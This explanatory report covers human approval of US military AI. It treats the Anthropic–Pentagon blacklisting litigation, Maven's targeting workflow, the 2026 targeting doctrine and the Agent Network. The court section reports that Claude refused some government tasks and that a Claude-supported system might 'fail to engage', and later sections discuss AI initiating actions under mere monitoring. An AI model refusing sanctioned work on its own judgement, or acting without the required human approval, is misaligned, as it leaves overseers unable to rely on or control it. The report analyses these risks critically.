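The Pentagon's wording would have offered less protection than it seems to, because the directive is a policy rather than a law. If the Pentagon withdrew it, an autonomous weapon that skipped the senior review could still be lawful. A limit in Anthropic's contract would have remained in force even if the Pentagon changed or withdrew the directive.

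After months of negotiations failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain in March 2026. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons. Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In a June memorandum, Trump ordered contract clauses or other measures to prevent any company from disabling an AI system the forces depend on.

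Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts disagreed about the designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with it. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a reprint of an ABC News story, quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

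On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude, which had already refused some tasks from government users. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that was open about its restrictions.

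Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, welcomed the ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". He is one of the officials who would have to approve an autonomous weapon before it could be developed. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering an appeal to the full court.

At the end of September, both rulings were still in effect. The Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work, while Lin's decision protected the company's other business with the government and those contractors. The appeals court ruled on whether the Pentagon had good enough grounds to exclude Claude, so its decision is not evidence that Claude could safely select targets.

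### A flexible standard or a fixed one

Supporters of a flexible standard argue that no single level of human control suits every weapon. A ship facing ten missiles has no time for ten separate approvals, but a munition that can circle for half an hour can often wait for one. A fixed rule could make exceptions for defence against missiles and shells, as the directive already does, but whoever wrote it would have to foresee every kind of weapon that needed one. The Pentagon had already widened its own list of exemptions by 2023, which a critic could take as a sign that exceptions tend to grow.

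Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons, and the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* warned that the directive could make the weapons easier to develop instead of controlling their development. One argument for a fixed rule is that the officials who decide what is "appropriate" under the present one work for the organisation that wants the weapon. They can decide in secret, and a president can order a new policy within 90 days.

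Pentagon officials have their own reason to be careful, because a bad weapon may kill American troops. The buyers of South Korea's Super aEgis II also asked for safeguards, though no law required them. This incentive gives foreign civilians less protection, because their deaths harm the armed forces less.

A fixed rule can also become an empty formality, as when a Patriot crew approved the shot that destroyed a British Tornado in 2003. This is a reason to give operators better evidence, not to stop requiring their approval.

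For the imaginary munition that searches for missile launchers, requiring approval would cause few problems while the radio link worked, because the operator would usually have time to look at the picture. But if an enemy jammed the link, a fixed rule would make the munition abandon any attack the operator had not yet approved, even if a launcher was about to fire at a city. The present rule allows three officials to decide, before the army uses the munition, whether it may attack on its own.

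## Human approval in American AI targeting systems, 2017 to 2026

American forces also use AI to find targets for weapons that people fire. Their main system for this, the Maven Smart System, searches satellite pictures, drone video and other intelligence for possible targets and helps military staff choose a weapon for each. People approve the targets and order the strikes. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, ten times as many as would have been possible without it.

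### Why the Pentagon does not call Maven a weapon

A targeting system carries out the early steps of the engagement sequence by detecting and identifying objects and proposing which ones to attack. It has no gun or warhead, so its mistakes hurt nobody until a person acts on them. But one system supplies targets to many guns, missiles and aircraft, so a software fault can affect all of them.

The Pentagon has long maintained that Maven is not a weapon. Officials at Palantir, the company that built it, argue that clicking a button to send coordinates to a fighter jet is not the same as releasing a munition, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. But when the journalist Katrina Manson asked General Christopher Donahue whether Maven was a weapons system, he answered "Oh, absolutely". *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) lists Donahue among the commanders of the 18th Airborne Corps,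 the army unit that developed Maven through a series of exercises.

If the Pentagon classified Maven as a weapon, it would have to test and supervise the system more strictly. But Maven would probably not need the senior review in Directive 3000.09, because people select its targets. The classification would matter more if the armed forces automated the steps that follow a person's approval.

Palantir says its software can already do much of this. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that a person can approve a target and leave the software to connect the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave approval through a phone or tablet. In another example, the software sent a message directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. A pilot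 who could not see the target would, much like the Igloo White crews over Laos, have little information besides coordinates.

### From drone video to a system for every command

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the memorandum that set up Project Maven in 2017. Its first task was to help analysts who spent up to 16 hours a day watching drone video for small signs of a threat. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main industry partner.

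Analysts needed more than better image recognition. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that they still had to move between eight disconnected screens and PowerPoint slides. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. The Maven Smart System puts the data on one map. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources.

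According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), by March 2026 every regional command was using Maven and the Pentagon had decided to give it stable long-term funding. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the number of users rose from about 20,000 in May 2025 to more than 100,000 in September 2026. Most of them probably never approve a strike, because the system is also used for planning and sharing intelligence.

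### One target, from the picture to the strike

In the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, a targeting officer of the 18th Airborne Corps described how his unit would have handled, in 2023, a satellite photograph of an area where an enemy had parked a mobile missile launcher.

Recognition software searches the whole image and marks any object that resembles a launcher. The marks appear on all staff screens at the same time. An analyst then accepts or rejects each one, and the developers use these decisions to improve the software.

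The staff compare an accepted detection with three documents that the commander has already approved: a list of the most valuable target types, standards a detection must meet to count as a target, and a guide to how and when to attack each type. The commander has therefore made part of the decision before anyone finds the launcher, much as an air-defence commander does by issuing a weapons control order.

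The staff can now nominate the launcher by adding it to Target Workbench, a part of Maven where they rank it against other targets. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Stanley needed only a "left click, right click, left click" to move a detection into the targeting process, according to Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*.

According to Probasco, the staff narrow the possible targets to lawful ones before ranking them. Some targets, presumably including a launcher beside a hospital, also need a separate procedure called Sensitive Target Approval and Review. In a January 2023 exercise, the corps used Maven to complete this review within two hours.

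Someone also has to estimate how many civilians the strike might harm and decide whether destroying the launcher justifies that harm. Maven can help with the estimate by showing information about civilians on the same map as the target, but it cannot make the decision. Lyngaas (2026) writes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the technology is not ready to weigh how much harm to civilians is acceptable, and that experts say people should never hand this judgement over.

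Maven then ranks the available weapons by criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel needed, and presents the options to the commander, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The army's targeting manual makes commanders the final authority for approving attacks and accepting risk, as Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* points out. Once the commander has chosen, Maven can send the target to the computer that directs the army's artillery or to an air operations centre. In the 2023 exercise, an artillery unit in Nevada fired live rounds at a target it had received this way, and a B-52 dropped live bombs at a base in North Carolina.

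Before a strike could kill the launcher's crew, an analyst would have to accept the detection, the staff validate it, a commander approve the strike and another crew fire. In theory, this is stricter than the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, which needs only one approval.

### How fast the decisions are

The published claims about Maven's speed differ widely, partly because they refer to different parts of the process.

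| Source | What took less time | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Field Artillery Association | Finding, developing and attacking a target | Days | Minutes |
| Stanley | "Targeting timelines" in the Iran war | Days | Seconds |
| Stanley | Coordinating targeting across the Middle East command | Weeks | Hours |

Both of Stanley's figures come from the same testimony, in which he said Maven and a related data system had enabled strikes on about 13,000 targets. Software may be able to turn a detection into a list of options in a few seconds, but a lawyer cannot review a strike that quickly. In the 2023 exercise, a sensitive target took up to two hours. The figure of seconds therefore probably leaves out most of the human checks, but if it does include them, they can hardly have been thorough.

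A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. People may have spent longer on each target, since many can work at once and staff can study a fixed target such as an airfield for months before a war. The average would be more worrying for targets found after the fighting began.

The army has also set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. A cell of 20 has 72,000 seconds of working time in an hour, so meeting the goal would allow 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. If two people had to check every target, each would have 36 seconds. Staff could dismiss obvious mistakes much faster and use the time saved on doubtful cases.

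Targeting often requires less haste than missile defence, because a fixed target such as a bridge will still be there hours later. A mobile launcher may drive away or fire, which is a good reason to decide quickly about launchers but not about buildings.

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without worsening judgements. CSIS's strongest evidence is the comparison with the Iraq cell, which measures how much work the staff completed, not how many targets they got wrong. General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps, also judged its progress by targeting efficiency. Maven may still have reduced mistakes, since people working by hand made many, but a count of targets cannot show whether it did.

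### What the person who approves can see

Two approvals are much better than one if the second person has different evidence. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and an analyst notices 80 per cent of the mistakes. Ten wrong targets get through. If a second person checks those ten against another source and also notices 80 per cent of the mistakes, two remain. If the second person looks at the same picture with the same label and trusts the analyst, nearly all ten may remain. The second approval for the Vincennes's attack in 1988 had this weakness.

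Maven could make this better or worse. It combines drone video, radar images and intercepted signals, so an analyst can quickly compare them and notice conflicts. But when everyone works from one screen, an error in the shared data reaches the analyst, the lawyer and the commander. The older systems were slow and awkward, but an officer who telephoned another unit or fetched a printout might have learned something the first screen didn't show.

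Several sources can agree and still be wrong. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009, when Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The intercepts may have led the snipers and gunners to expect an enemy, in which case the three reports were less independent than they seemed.

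Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, because it calculates probabilities from patterns and cannot judge what a person intends. His own case supports the first point better than the second, since human judgement failed. It also shows that human approval is a weak safeguard when the person approving has no reason to doubt what he is told.

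Soldiers in the army's exercises noticed that the recognition software performed worse when the weather changed, and the developers improved it. This was possible because the soldiers knew what the software should have found and had the engineers with them.

This kind of check is harder with language models, which CSIS says Maven also uses. They can search thousands of detections for patterns over time and suggest what an enemy intends. Claude, the model at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, helped to flag possible targets in Iran, according to Lyngaas's sources. An analyst can compare a box marked "launcher" with the vehicle inside it. But if a model identifies a warehouse as a missile unit's supplier from 3,000 detections over two months, the analyst can't confirm or refute that from any single picture and would need hours to retrace the reasoning.

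### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine sets out how all the services decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg reviewed a copy and described it in June.

A new chapter on the future describes present systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

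"Initiates actions" could mean very different things. The software might order a satellite to take another picture of the launcher, which would harm nobody and might prevent a mistake. But if it sent the launcher's position to an artillery unit with an order to fire, and a person could only watch and intervene, a veto would have replaced the commander's approval. The doctrine's definition of "in the loop" also differs from the usual one, because a system could start the process itself and still wait for a commander's consent at the end.

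The doctrine warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. It tells the forces to avoid depending too much on AI without human oversight, the habit investigators found in Patriot crews. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting says that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for obeying the laws of war, whatever tools they use.

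A Pentagon official assured Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and also said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the new chapter is about the future, but it does not guarantee that present practice will last. That spring, Hegseth had told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", but Lyngaas found that the law only makes commanders responsible for such decisions and does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI.

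The new doctrine could also lead to better checks. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software might compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and alert a person to anything odd. Unlike a second signature, this would give the approver evidence from outside the military's own data.

### The Agent Network

On 25 June 2026, the day Bloomberg described the doctrine, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced a set of AI tools called the Agent Network. Its agents are programs that carry out a series of tasks without a person prompting each one. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, they will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department is developing them with its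 commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America.

In Stanley's demonstration of Maven, a person decided which detection to pursue. With the Agent Network, software could detect a development, gather the evidence and draft a response before anyone asked. According to the announcement, the network does not select or strike targets autonomously, and commanders remain in charge of every decision. But if an agent chooses the three options a commander sees, it has already done much of the selecting, even if the commander can reject all three.

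MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the network's first uses will include "predictive targeting" and that people will keep "supervisory roles". If predictive targeting means working out where an enemy will be, the commander may have to approve an attack on a place that still looks empty. The term "supervisory roles" is weaker than the promise that commanders will be in charge of every decision, because a supervisor might approve each attack or only watch for problems.

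### Would approval catch a mistake?

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The army's exercises could help test this. In June 2023, the 18th Airborne Corps held "1,000 Decisions an Hour", an exercise that put its analysts under stress by giving them thousands of detections. The Army Research Laboratory and the government's satellite-imagery agency recorded the results and used them to improve the recognition software.

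Those records should show how often analysts rejected a detection, but not how many mistakes they missed. If they rejected 2 per cent, the software might have been right 98 per cent of the time, or it might have been right 90 per cent of the time and the analysts missed four mistakes out of five. To find out which, testers would have to insert detections they knew were wrong, such as a fuel lorry labelled as a launcher, and count how many the analysts approved. They could then repeat the test with 30 seconds for each target instead of five minutes, and see how many more mistakes the analysts approved.

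The air force ran a series of war games in 2025 in which AI systems recommended how to respond to battlefield problems. Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the games, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. These speed figures don't measure whether an officer would have noticed a bad recommendation.

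Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to review one problem, so in practice he would read only the few that the software ranked highest. He could reject a bad option among those, but he would probably never see a better one ranked two hundredth.
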